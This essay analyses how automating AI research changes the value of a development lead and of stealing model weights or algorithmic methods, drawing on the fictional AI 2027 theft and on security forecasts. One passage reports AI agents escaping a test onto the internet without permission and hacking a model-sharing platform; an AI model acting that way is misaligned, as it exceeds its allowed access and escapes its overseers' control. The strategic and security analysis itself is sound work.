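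The formula assumes that the lag stays the same when research speeds up. Whether it does depends on who can use the AI. If the leader keeps it in-house, the follower has to build its own. During the six months this takes, the leader moves at m times the old pace while the follower continues at the old pace. After that, both move at the faster pace, and the gap stays at 6m months of ordinary progress. If the leader instead sells the AI to everyone on the first day, both speed up together. The follower stays six months of ordinary progress behind, but at m = 3 it covers that distance in two months. The lag falls from L to L/m, and the lead is still worth six months of ordinary progress.

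So the premise is true if developers keep the speed-up to themselves rather than share it at once. Companies fall in between, since they often use new models for their own research before releasing them. Hanson also pointed out that a big technological change makes the outcome of any contest less predictable, which is bad for whoever is ahead. A follower might find a better method and overtake the leader, which the formula can't represent.

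### The arithmetic when progress accelerates

If r, the returns to research effort, is above 1, a fixed lag opens up a growing gap. In the 17-month example from Chan and colleagues, the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76 percent as long as the one before, so the time needed for n doublings is

t = 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^n) / 0.24 = 18.75 × (1 − 0.76^n) months

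Solving for n gives the number of doublings after t months:

n = ln(1 − t/18.75) / ln(0.76)

In month 17 the leader has completed 8.64 doublings, while a follower six months behind on the same curve has completed 3.22. The leader is 5.42 doublings ahead, so its software is about 43 times (2^5.42) as efficient as the follower's. If each doubling had kept taking 4.5 months, a six-month lead would have been 1.33 doublings, and the leader's software would have been only 2.5 times as efficient.

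The table shows how many times more efficient the leader's software is than that of a follower six months behind, at different dates. The last column uses the fading case from the earlier discussion of r, where each doubling takes 23 percent longer than the one before.

| Month | Constant pace | Accelerating (r about 1.4) | Fading (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
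| 15 | 2.5 | 11 | 1.9 |
| 17 | 2.5 | 43 | 1.8 |

For the first year, acceleration makes little difference. A follower in month 12 could make up for its worse software with five times as many chips, which is a lot but conceivable. Nearly all of the gap opens in the last few months. In month 17, a follower just one month behind has software about a third as efficient as the leader's, a bigger gap than a six-month lag produces at a constant pace.

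The figure of 43 is sensitive to small changes in the inputs because month 17 is close to the point where the model breaks down. Using the unrounded 76.3 percent instead of 76 percent reduces the gap in that month to about 35-fold. The choice of r matters far more. With r at 1.2, the lowest of the central estimates that Chan and colleagues use, and β unchanged, the gap is only about 4-fold.

At the old pace, 5.42 doublings would take about 24 months, so the follower is two years of ordinary progress behind. The simple formula gives the same result when the six-month lag is multiplied by the leader's average speed over those months, which was about four times the old pace. Using the leader's final speed, more than ten times the old pace, would give over 60 months. Whenever progress is speeding up, multiplying the lag by the latest speed exaggerates the lead, because the leader was slower for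 most of that period.

Bostrom's test does not settle this case. The takeoff lasts about 17 months and the lag is six months, so the follower is 11 months into its own acceleration when the leader reaches ten times the old pace. The leader is greatly superior for a short period, and the value of its lead depends on what it can do in that time.

### From better software to more power

A country whose software becomes 43 times as efficient doesn't become 43 times as strong, because its industry may not improve at the same rate. Kokotajlo's comparison with the Industrial Revolution assumes that everything speeds up together. A navy thirty years ahead had better ships and also the steelworks, fuel and trained crews to keep them at sea. A software intelligence explosion needs no new chips or factories, so the leader might end up with much better software but much the same industry. Chan and colleagues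 accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation all take time. Yudkowsky argued similarly in 2008 that a country that got self-replicating machines a week early would still have to design weapons for them to build, and meanwhile its rivals would still have their nuclear missiles.

This objection is weakest where software is itself the weapon. Chan and colleagues warn that a modest military lead could become decisive, and their example is cyberspace. A cyberattacker doesn't need a new factory, and 43 times as many AI hackers on the same chips could matter within days. Defenders can use AI too, but they are slowed by the need for their organisations to approve and install the fixes. Kokotajlo suggests another route, which avoids a direct contest of force: a company with better AI might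 gain control of its own government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some dirty tricks. But he admits that he has no good alternative to economic output as a measure of how much power an AI lead brings.

A lead might also last for economic reasons. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead that becomes permanent because better AI, wider use and reinvestment reinforce one another. A developer that spends its six months winning customers and buying chips could stay ahead after its rivals have matched its software. But customers take time to change how they work, and data centres take time to build, so in those areas a six-month lead is worth about as much as it always was. The extra value of a lead is therefore greatest in AI research and cyber operations, and smallest where the result depends on construction or manufacturing.

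### Copying and fading returns

Followers usually copy faster than leaders invent, because they know which idea worked and can skip the failed experiments. A lead of a few months could still be worth more when AI speeds up research. Suppose a follower always needs three months to notice, understand and reproduce an advance. At the pace of human researchers, that delay puts it three months of progress behind. If the leader speeds up tenfold, the same delay puts the follower behind by thirty months of progress at the human pace. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up only a little, because they depend on people and institutions that AI doesn't speed up much.

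But copying is also research, and AI can do it. If the follower's AI reproduces results ten times as fast, copying takes nine days instead of three months, and the gap goes back to three months of ordinary progress. The follower then needs good AI of its own and has to know what to copy. A developer that publishes nothing and sells no access gives it little to work from. Kokotajlo conceded that AI might make leaking and spying easier. He said he wasn't very confident on this point, which much of his argument depends on.

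If r is below 1, the gap narrows even without copying. In the fading case, it drops from 2.4-fold in month 6 to 1.8-fold in month 17 and about 1.3-fold after five years. The follower stays six months behind, but less progress happens in each six months. A defender of the premise can reply that progress might fade from a very high starting point, because full automation would enlarge the research workforce so suddenly. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes this point. If automation made progress ten times as fast at first, and the pace then halved every year, progress after one year would still be five times as fast as before automation. A six-month lead would be worth a great deal for some time, though less each month.

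The lead also shrinks eventually in the explosive case. Chan and colleagues note that r must at some point fall below 1, because software can't improve for ever on physical hardware. Once the leader nears that limit, the follower starts to catch up. A software lead is therefore temporary, and its value depends on whether the owner can turn it into a more lasting advantage before others catch up.

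### Spending the lead on safety

A leader may also choose to use up its lead by slowing down. Hanson expected that developers who took the danger seriously would isolate their AI systems, test the systems' values and slow development enough to keep track of it. Yudkowsky thought testing could not guarantee safety, but his preferred approach was also slow, because each improvement would have to wait for proof that it preserved the AI's goals.

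A pause gives up more progress when research is faster. At a constant tenfold pace, a three-month pause gives up half of a six-month lead, or thirty months of ordinary progress. If the leader in the accelerating example stops in month 14 and restarts in month 17, its software will then be 3.4 times as efficient as the follower's, when it could have been 43 times as efficient without the pause. If it reaches in month 20 the level it would have reached in month 17, its software will be about 12 times as efficient as the follower's.

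Yet this is also a reason to value a lead more highly. A developer six months ahead can stop for three months without being overtaken, but one only three weeks ahead can't. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up safety research as well. If it made that research ten times faster, a three-month pause would allow two and a half years of ordinary safety work. That is probably too hopeful, because people still have to check the results, and better models don't make them read or think faster. Chan and colleagues also report that recent AI systems have become harder to oversee.

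To plan a pause, the developer has to know how far ahead it is. A rival that has secretly copied the model may look six months behind when it is only weeks behind, and a three-month pause could let that rival overtake the developer.

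## What a thief gains from a stolen model

Premise 3 is that the speed of automated research comes from assets that others can copy or take, and model weights are the clearest example. A thief can want the weights for different reasons, and automating AI research changes only one of them.

### A tool or a workforce

A thief can use a stolen model as a tool to get advice on building a weapon, break into computer networks or run products. The thief can also use it to do AI research, first to improve the model and then to build its successors. Stolen models were useful as tools before AI did any research, and companies would have to guard model weights even if AI never did research.

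Sella Nevo, the director of RAND's Meselson Center, was mainly worried about misuse of a stolen model as a tool (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). Nevo said that a thief skips the cost of training, which estimates put at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model at the time usually cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The developer can't monitor what the thief does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that thieves don't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage companies to deploy their models safely.

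A thief doesn't need many chips to use a stolen model as a tool. A few copies are enough to answer a terrorist's questions about a pathogen. Hackers gain more from running many copies, since thousands can look for weaknesses at once, but even a few would give a small group skills it lacked.

The output of a research workforce depends heavily on its size. A stolen model that can do research can also become more dangerous after the theft. Clymer and colleagues compare AI agents that copy themselves onto the internet to ticking time bombs, which might become extremely dangerous only after months or years of self-improvement. A thief with the resources to improve a stolen model creates the same problem. The developer can test its own copy to learn roughly what the thief can do now, but if the model can do research, that test won't show what the thief may be able to do later.

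### How many researchers a thief could run

Chan and colleagues get their figure of 20 million AI researchers, for a company with OpenAI's chips, from a single division:

10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

A thief gets the weights but none of the chips. The table below scales the estimate, with its tenfold margin of error either way, down for thieves with less compute. The one-sixteenth row is based on a figure from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which says the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. The last column sets aside four-fifths of the chips for experiments. This is about how the leading company divides its compute between experiments and AI researchers in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. The two thieves with less compute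 are illustrations, not estimates of what any real country or group could do.

| Chips compared with OpenAI's | AI researchers | Range | AI researchers if four-fifths of chips go to experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 20 million | 2 million to 200 million | 4 million |
| One sixteenth | 1.25 million | 125,000 to 12.5 million | 250,000 |
| One ten-thousandth | 2,000 | 200 to 20,000 | 400 |

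The ratios are more reliable than the totals. If a day's research takes ten times as many tokens as Chan and colleagues assume, the developer and the thief can each run only a tenth as many AI researchers, but the developer still has 16 times as many as the thief.

A ratio between countries is a poor guide to the ratio between two companies, though, because the companies in each country have to share its chips. If OpenAI owned a quarter of the American chips, China as a whole would have a quarter as many chips as OpenAI, not a sixteenth. A single Chinese company would have fewer. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors he needed 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. OpenAI planned to run its automated research intern on about eight times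 as much effective compute as DeepSeek had in total, so if DeepSeek stole the intern, it could run it on only about an eighth of that compute, even using every chip it owned.

China can't quickly make up the difference by manufacturing chips, since the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours. Chinese companies rent a lot of compute abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. Rented compute may be less useful to a thief, who would have to put a stolen model on someone else's servers.

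### Experiments need chips too

Even the smallest thief in the table would have 2,000 AI researchers, a staff comparable in size to the thousands of human researchers at a leading AI company. But the thief's AI researchers would have only a ten-thousandth of the chips that the company's researchers have for their experiments.

Greenblatt's formula for software progress, in which research compute has an exponent of 0.45, gives a rough idea of how much a shortage of chips would slow a thief. Suppose the thief had as many AI researchers as the leader but only a sixteenth of the chips for experiments. Its software would improve (1/16)^0.45, or 0.29, times as fast as the leader's. In reality the AI researchers run on chips too, so the thief would also have only a sixteenth as many of them, and its software would improve a sixteenth as fast.

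This is probably too pessimistic for a follower. The formula describes original research and leaves out copying, which is one way developers with few chips keep up today. It may also be inaccurate under conditions so different from those at a leading company.

A thief might also avoid the experiments that need the most compute by improving the stolen model through post-training. Clymer and colleagues describe one way this might work, in which a model generates training data, learns from it and gets better at generating more. If post-training can improve a model greatly, which is still unclear, a thief with few chips has much more to gain.

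Premise 3 is therefore only partly true for stolen weights. The weights give the thief AI researchers as skilled as the leader's, but the thief's own chips determine how many copies it can run and how many experiments those copies can do.

### How fast a stolen model ages

A theft closes the gap between thief and leader at once, and the gap then reopens if the leader's research is faster. After t months,

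gap = (leader's multiplier − thief's multiplier) × t months of ordinary progress

Suppose, for illustration, that the leader's progress multiplier is 10 and the thief's is 4. Three months after the theft, the thief is 18 months of ordinary progress behind. Without the theft, the thief's multiplier would have been 1, and the gap would have grown by 27 months in the same period.

Without the theft, the follower would also still have the old gap to close. If that gap was six months of ordinary progress, the follower would now be 33 months behind instead of 18, so the theft has gained it 15 months. This benefit grows by three months with every month that passes, even as the leader pulls away. A stolen model soon looks old beside the leader's latest one, but the thief can benefit from it long after that.

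Delays reduce the thief's gain. If the thief needs a month to get the model running, the leader pulls ahead by nine months during that month and by six in each of the next two, so the gap after three months is 21 months.

The example also assumes that the thief has a lot of chips. By Greenblatt's formula, a thief needs about 40 percent of the leader's compute to reach a multiplier of 4 when the leader's is 10. With one sixteenth of the leader's compute, the formula gives a multiplier of about 0.6, which is lower than the 1 the follower had without the stolen model. The true figure is probably higher because of copying, but a thief with so few chips would still get little acceleration after the initial jump.

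Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that a stolen model becoming outdated matters if the worry is which country has the most capable models, although the theft might still give the thief years of advantage. It matters much less if the worry is misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has released a better one.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of such a theft is the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, in which an American company called OpenBrain automates its research ahead of its competitors. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50 percent faster with the help of its model Agent-1, and China could speed up its own research by nearly as much if it stole the weights. The leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal a model, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain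 would notice and tighten its security. So the spies have to decide whether to steal Agent-1 now or wait for a better model.

Waiting for Agent-2 is the better choice. By January 2027 Agent-2 can triple the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. If a thief got the same multipliers from the stolen models, it would lose four months of ordinary progress by waiting eight months, but would make that up in under three months with Agent-2's greater speed. It would also have a newer model. The risk is that OpenBrain might improve its security before the theft.

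In the scenario AI 2027, China steals the AI model Agent-2 in February 2027. The attackers use an insider's access to copy the model's file in small parts from about 25 servers in under two hours. The American president orders retaliatory cyberattacks on the Chinese AI company DeepCent, but they do little immediate damage because China has already cut much of its computing off from outside networks.

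DeepCent still has to get the model working well. In the notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland give DeepCent about half of OpenBrain's processing power, spread over a larger number of worse chips of several kinds, which makes its training code slower and more likely to fail. By August it has retrained the stolen model and is two months behind OpenBrain. Its research multiplier is 10, compared with OpenBrain's 25, mainly because it has less compute.

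DeepCent has cut its lag from six months to two, but it has fallen further behind in algorithmic progress. Before the theft, OpenBrain's multiplier was between 1.5 and 3, so a six-month lag was worth 9 to 18 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. In the summer the multiplier rises from 10 to 25, so a two-month lag is worth 20 to 50 months. DeepCent would be much worse off without Agent-2, but one theft hasn't kept it level with OpenBrain.

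### Would one theft be enough?

Some readers thought it naive to assume that China would steal the weights only once, since in the story it already has spies inside OpenBrain and could also use distillation. One author agreed that a second theft was very plausible and said the choice had been a toss-up. He left it out mainly because OpenBrain and the American government could quickly make another theft much harder, and because China was only two or three months behind and so had less to gain.

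The second reason is hard to reconcile with the scenario's numbers. A theft in August would close a gap of 20 to 50 months of ordinary progress, more than the February theft closed, so China would have a stronger motive to steal again than it had the first time.

The first reason is better, but it depends on the size of the file. Agent-3 is about 10 terabytes. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, OpenBrain closes many of the fast connections out of its data centres, so copying the model in an operation like the first would take more than three months. At 10 terabytes per 90 days, a one-terabyte model would take nine days. One person who commented on the scenario before publication has since become less confident in such limits. Developers have been moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and it may be possible to compress models further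 than he had expected. He guesses that China would have stolen at least the results of this later training, and probably the full weights too.

Faster progress also makes slow thefts less worthwhile. At a multiplier of 10, a file that takes three months to copy is 30 months of ordinary progress out of date when the last piece arrives. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, describes the largest state operations as lasting several years, with about 1,000 people and a budget of up to $1 billion. In the scenario, less than a year separates Agent-2 from AI that is much better than the best humans at every mental task. That leaves time for only a few operations that take months, and an operation that takes years would not finish in time if it started from nothing.

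A spy agency can do most of the preparation before it knows which model it will steal. In the AI 2027 scenario, China's spies have been inside OpenBrain for years before the theft. Russia tries to steal Agent-2 at about the same time but fails, because it started too late and infiltrated the wrong places. A fast takeoff therefore makes early preparation more valuable. It also means that a developer that has found no attempt to copy its weights may still have a thief inside its network.

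AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, describes a world with several leading American companies in which China again steals Agent-2, this time while more than six months behind.

### How the dates compare with events

The fictional theft in *AI 2027* is set in February 2027, two months from now. In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the predicted pace on quantitative measures. At that rate, the events of February 2027 would happen around February 2028.

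AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. With an automated coder, a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In November the group shortened its forecasts again. It thinks AI able to automate all AI research is more likely than not to arrive in 2027, the year the scenario gave. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, putting the chance below 50 percent, "but not so far under".

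AI research may be speeding up slightly sooner than it does in the scenario. METR's central estimate this autumn was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches that point in March 2027, when its algorithmic progress is four times as fast, which Kokotajlo and Lifland treat as roughly a doubling of overall progress. But METR's estimate is uncertain, and its low figure of 1.3 times would put Anthropic close to where OpenBrain was in early 2026.

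80,000 Hours puts Chinese models about six and a half months behind American ones, which is about the lag the scenario predicted. Security is a little worse than in the scenario, where OpenBrain reached RAND's level 3 by mid-2026. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or slightly below that level in December.

But China's chip shortage is worse than in the scenario. There, China had about 12 percent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. If the United States has 16 times as much compute as China, China has only about 6 percent of the two countries' combined total. The Chinese government also starts merging the country's AI companies in 2026 in the scenario, but Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others still build their own models. A theft today would probably be at least as easy as in the scenario, but the thief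 would have more trouble using the stolen model.

### What the file leaves out

A thief may not know the network's exact design, and can't always work it out from the weights. The thief also needs people who understand machine learning. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that such things were "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. That is fair for a thief who wants a tool, but a thief who wants a research workforce lacks more of what it needs.

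An AI researcher may be a system of several models rather than a single file. Each AI coder at OpenBrain uses the equivalent of about eight copies of Agent-3, some of which may be smaller or specialised models. Without the other models and the software that coordinates them, a thief has only part of the system. OpenBrain also spends about $4 billion a year on people who record themselves doing long tasks, and it trains models on the recordings. A thief who steals Agent-2 benefits from that training but doesn't get the recordings, which the thief may want for training a successor. The stolen copy also doesn't receive OpenBrain's daily updates to the weights.

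A thief also doesn't get the human staff. *AI 2027* estimates that in June 2027, when OpenBrain's algorithms are improving ten times as fast as they would without AI, removing all the human researchers would still slow research by 50 percent. Research with real models depends on people at least as much. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced humans can complete in hours or days. A thief without experienced researchers would get stuck on problems that OpenAI's staff could solve.

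A capable model could supply some of what the thief lacks. In the scenario's notes, Agent-2 helps DeepCent fix most of its problems with mismatched chips in about a month. This is a guess about a fictional model, but a reasonable one, because real models are already good at making code run faster. Software that coordinates several AI researchers is also within reach. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be somewhat lower than at the main conference.

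Training data is harder to replace. A model can't easily generate its own practice material for long tasks that need a person to judge the result, and those are the tasks OpenBrain buys recordings for.

Some of the staff's know-how may already be in the weights. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that OpenBrain trains its models partly on its own code, which is good practice material for AI research. A thief could then ask the stolen model how its makers did things, though its answers might be wrong or incomplete. The thief would have to rediscover anything that wasn't in the training data. The record of failed experiments is especially hard to replace, because even a brilliant researcher can't always tell which ideas will fail without trying them. The stolen model can do the research work, but the thief still needs chips to run the experiments.

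### A superpower, a rival company and a criminal group

A superpower has the best chance of stealing the weights and plenty of uses for them. By Dean's classification, it can spend a thousand times as much on one operation as a crime syndicate can. It can use the model for hacking or military planning while its own companies use it for research. In *AI 2027*, however, Russia regularly steals algorithmic secrets from American companies and gets little from them, because it has no large AI project of its own. A thief without such a project would also get little from stolen weights if it wanted a research workforce. China has AI companies that could use the model for research, and its gain would depend on how many chips it could bring together for them.

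A rival company could make the best use of the file, because it may have about as many chips as the victim, experienced staff, and its own data and tools. If both companies then have the same multiplier, the gap between them doesn't reopen, apart from what the rival loses while getting the model running. But the rival may have less to gain at the start, because in the scenario OpenBrain's American competitors are only three to nine months behind.

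A rival company also has more to lose than a foreign intelligence agency. If it used a stolen model for research, it would have to hide this from many of its own engineers, and discovery could bring criminal charges and drive away customers. Hiring the victim's researchers is a safer way to learn its methods. A company whose government approves of the theft would have less to fear, so in practice a superpower and a rival company may be partners, as they are in the scenario.

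A criminal group could pay for AI researchers much more easily than for their experiments. Dean puts the budget of crime syndicates and terrorist organisations at up to $1 million and their teams at about ten professionals. At Nevo's 2024 price of half a cent per thousand tokens, a researcher-day of 500,000 tokens costs $2.50, so $1 million would pay for about 1,100 AI researchers working every day for a year. If the stolen model cost ten times as much to run, the group could still afford about 110. But it might still be unable to train a better model from scratch, because training Gemini Ultra cost nearly 200 times the group's entire budget.

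Most criminals would have little reason to use a stolen model for AI research. They could retrain it cheaply for hacking, demand a ransom from its developer or sell it to a government with enough chips to do the research. For terrorists, the model might be dangerous enough without doing any AI research. In *AI 2027*, an outside evaluator trains a small version of Agent-3 on public data about biological weapons, and it appears very good at guiding amateurs through making them. The government in the story concludes that terrorists with the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation.

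A stolen model might also help a small group get more computing power by breaking into other people's servers. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI's agents got onto the internet without permission during a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were looking for information, but a thief could tell a model to look for computing power instead. Hijacked servers would be a poor substitute for a data centre, because they would be scattered and their owners might notice the extra load.

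Such a group may gain more by waiting than by hacking. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, partly because of better chips. Even at the slowest of those rates, a research project that costs $80 million today would cost less than $1 million in two years. The leaders would be far ahead by then, but a group that wanted to cause harm wouldn't need to catch up.

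## Whether stolen methods are worth more than stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets a finished model but not most of the methods that produced it. Premise 3 also counts those methods, or algorithmic insights, among the assets that others can take, and a rival that trains its own models may want them more than the weights. Automating AI research makes both more valuable to steal, but it probably raises the value of the weights more.

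### What makes an insight worth stealing

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues group insights by when a developer uses them. Pre-training insights include new network designs and better ways of cleaning data. Post-training insights improve an existing model, often cheaply. Deployment insights make a finished model faster, cheaper to run or better at answering, for example by storing its weights less precisely or prompting it to reason in steps. The cheap methods may matter most for misuse, since a small team can apply them to an open-weight model without paying for a large training run.

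Some insights are much easier to steal than others. A training trick may fit in a few sentences, while a complete training pipeline can take tens of thousands of lines of code. The risk of theft also rises as more staff need an insight and keep it in more places. Outsiders can easily work out some insights from a product, such as the basic idea of a reasoning model, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign.

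In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI disclosed how well its models predict text, and accepted that this would show competitors more clearly where it stood. A rival can use a published score like this to learn how far behind it is, but the score doesn't show it how to catch up.

How much a thief gains depends partly on whether the insight works on other models, chips and tasks, and on how long it gives an advantage over what others have. The transformer was widely applicable and long-lasting, yet the idea was small enough to leak in an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. Their comparison of methods with weights rests on argument, without estimates of what any particular theft would be worth.

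### Running one model or improving all the later ones

Stolen weights give a thief a capability that is ready to deploy. A stolen insight has what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a generative advantage, because the thief can apply it to one model after another. They therefore consider some insights more strategically valuable than any single model.

Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Someone who stole the core techniques before researchers published them in 2017 would have had no model to run, but could have made any large language model they trained much more useful and better behaved. The advantage would have compounded with each generation of models.

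The example is weaker than it looks, because an early theft is worth something only if the thief can use the method before everyone else learns it. In 2017 there were no large language models to improve in this way. OpenAI's well-known paper on applying the method to them dates from 2022, and by then anyone could read about the original technique.

The thief also needs chips, data and skilled engineers, though a thief who lacks them could sell the insight to someone better equipped. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite DeepSeek to show that good methods can make up for a shortage of chips. Its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the compute. But DeepSeek still had a lot of hardware. Outside analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million, and its figure of $5.6 million for V3's final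 training run left out earlier research and experiments.

Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) gives an idea of how much good training methods can save. Magic, a small AI developer, matched the pre-trained version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute. It then spent about $4 million on a larger run, which produced a model that predicted text better than any open base model. The company estimates that a model this capable would otherwise cost more than $100 million to train. A thief would save that much only if its own methods were no better than the public ones, and the largest developers may have private methods that are just as good.

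Aschenbrenner made a stronger claim in 2024. In the "Lock Down the Labs" chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that within a few years, the breakthroughs AI companies were then working on would matter more than having a cluster of chips 10 or 100 times larger. He concluded that methods needed the highest security years before weights did.

That figure was too high for a rival close behind at the old pace of research. Better methods used to triple the effect of a given amount of compute each year, so a tenfold gain took about two years and a hundredfold gain about four. Chinese models are roughly six and a half months behind American ones. If a rival's methods lag by that much, stealing the missing ones would help only as much as having 1.8 times the compute. If AI made methods improve four times as fast, closing the same lag would help as much as having 11 times the compute. Even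 then, the thief would not catch up with a leader that had the same methods and more chips.

### Which theft closes more of the gap

The earlier example, in which the leader has a progress multiplier of 10 and the thief has a multiplier of 4, can be extended to compare the two thefts. Suppose the thief's methods start six months of ordinary progress behind the leader's, and that training a model would take the thief three months. If it copies only the weights, it gets the multiplier of 4 at once but still has to discover the missing methods. If it copies only the methods, it catches up on those, but its multiplier stays at 1 until it has trained a model that can automate its research.

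The table shows how far behind in methods the thief is, in months of ordinary progress.

| What the thief copies | At once | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 33 | 60 |
| Weights only | 6 | 24 | 42 |
| Methods only | 0 | 27 | 45 |
| Both | 0 | 18 | 36 |

Stolen weights come out slightly more valuable than stolen methods, but this depends on the assumptions. The methods would be worth more if the thief could train a model in under two months or started more than nine months behind. A thief without enough chips for a large training run would do better with the weights.

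Without automation, every multiplier is 1, so stealing the weights doesn't speed up the thief's research, while stealing the methods still closes the six-month gap. Automation therefore raises the value of both, but it raises the value of the weights more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't consider this effect. They distinguish the capacity to build frontier AI from the ability to use one instance of it, but that distinction weakens once the instance can do AI research.

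A thief may not have to choose between weights and methods. Banerjee suspects that anyone able to steal a company's weights has probably taken many of its secrets too.

### One kilobyte and two terabytes

Dean compares how much data each kind of thief has to move. In his forecast for *AI 2027*, a company fails to protect its methods if a thief gets more than 1 kilobyte of the 10 kilobytes of most useful information from the past month. One kilobyte is about 170 words, or a longish paragraph. The weights take up about 2 terabytes, which is 2 billion times as much. (Dean puts the ratio at around a million, which doesn't match his own figures.)

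The kilobyte is an assumption, and many insights won't fit in a paragraph, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. A training pipeline of 50,000 lines, at 40 characters a line, takes up 2 megabytes, a millionth the size of the weights. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's connections are so restricted that copying a 10-terabyte model takes three months. The whole pipeline would get out over the same connections in less than two seconds. Limits on data transfer therefore do almost nothing to protect methods, although they are important for protecting weights.

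A thief still has to identify the small part of the stolen code and documents that matters. AI probably makes that easier, since a model can search a large collection faster than human analysts.

### How long a stolen insight stays valuable

An insight stops giving an advantage when somebody finds a better method or independently discovers the same one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that this may take weeks or years. They don't discuss how automation would change the timing, but if AI speeds up research at several companies, both should happen sooner.

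*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. By these estimates, that compute has halved every six to eight months, so the field needs about that long to match the gain from a single method that halves training compute. If methods improved ten times as fast, it would need 18 to 24 days. At that pace, a thief that took three months to train a model with the stolen method would finish after the leader had made about four or five more such gains.

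There are signs that methods are already improving faster. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who thinks more efficient use of compute is a very large part of the recent acceleration. Zvi also notes that OpenAI's pre-training score changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. These scores don't measure progress in post-training, so they can't show that all kinds of methods are improving faster.

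An insight can remain useful long after it stops being exclusive. For example, a developer that didn't know about the transformer could make little use of many later discoveries. But a stolen insight gives the thief a shorter lead over others who lack it.

If stolen material goes out of date sooner, a thief with a continuing source has a greater advantage over one who steals once. An insider who regularly passes on a page of notes could keep a rival close to the leader's methods, even if each page were soon out of date. Weights are too large to pass on regularly in this way if the company restricts its network connections. These conclusions follow from the size of notes and weights and the pace of research, but nobody has tested them.

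### From people's memories to machine records

Staff carry much of a company's know-how in their heads and take it with them when they change jobs. Automation is likely to move more of it into code, plans and experiment logs that AI agents write. This is also an inference, based on how much work agents already do. At OpenAI, the median researcher used model output worth $2,400 a day at public prices in October 2026, up 62 percent in a month.

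A company can protect such records on guarded servers, as it does with weights, more easily than it can protect what a researcher remembers. But a full set of logs is worth more to a thief than one person's recollections because it includes the failed experiments, which the thief could then avoid repeating. In The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, two leading contributors to a public AI training contest reported that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

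AI systems can also spread secrets inside a company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may reveal one team's methods to a team that isn't supposed to see them. An automated researcher that needs to combine ideas from many teams creates the same problem on a larger scale.

Automation could help protect secrets by reducing the number of people who need to know them. Dean forecast that about 2,000 employees at the leading American company would have access to the most important recent insights in 2026, falling to 200 during 2027 and about 100 by the end of that year. He assumed that about 0.5 percent of such staff were initially passing information to the other side, roughly the rate among key staff on the Manhattan Project. At that rate, a group of 2,000 would include ten compromised people on average. A group of 100 would still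 have a 39 percent chance of including at least one, and one person could leak a secret short enough to fit in a paragraph.

The forum post *speculating on secret intelligence explosions* describes how such a company might work. A few scientists direct thousands of AI workers, and the workers' owner can monitor everything they do and erase their memories afterwards. An AI assistant could also use restricted material to help employees without giving them general access to it. Secrecy would then do less damage to research, as long as the assistant didn't reveal more than it should.

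No leading company could shrink its research staff that far today without slowing down. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that take four to eight, without human help. OpenAI still describes humans as central to its research. For now, automation creates more records to steal without greatly reducing the number of people who know what is in them.

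### Whether a stolen model can rediscover its methods

A thief may be able to get some methods by asking the stolen model, if its developer trained it on internal material. A reader of Banerjee's article doubted that current models had been trained on any such material. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend controls on using insights as training data because a stolen model might reveal them.

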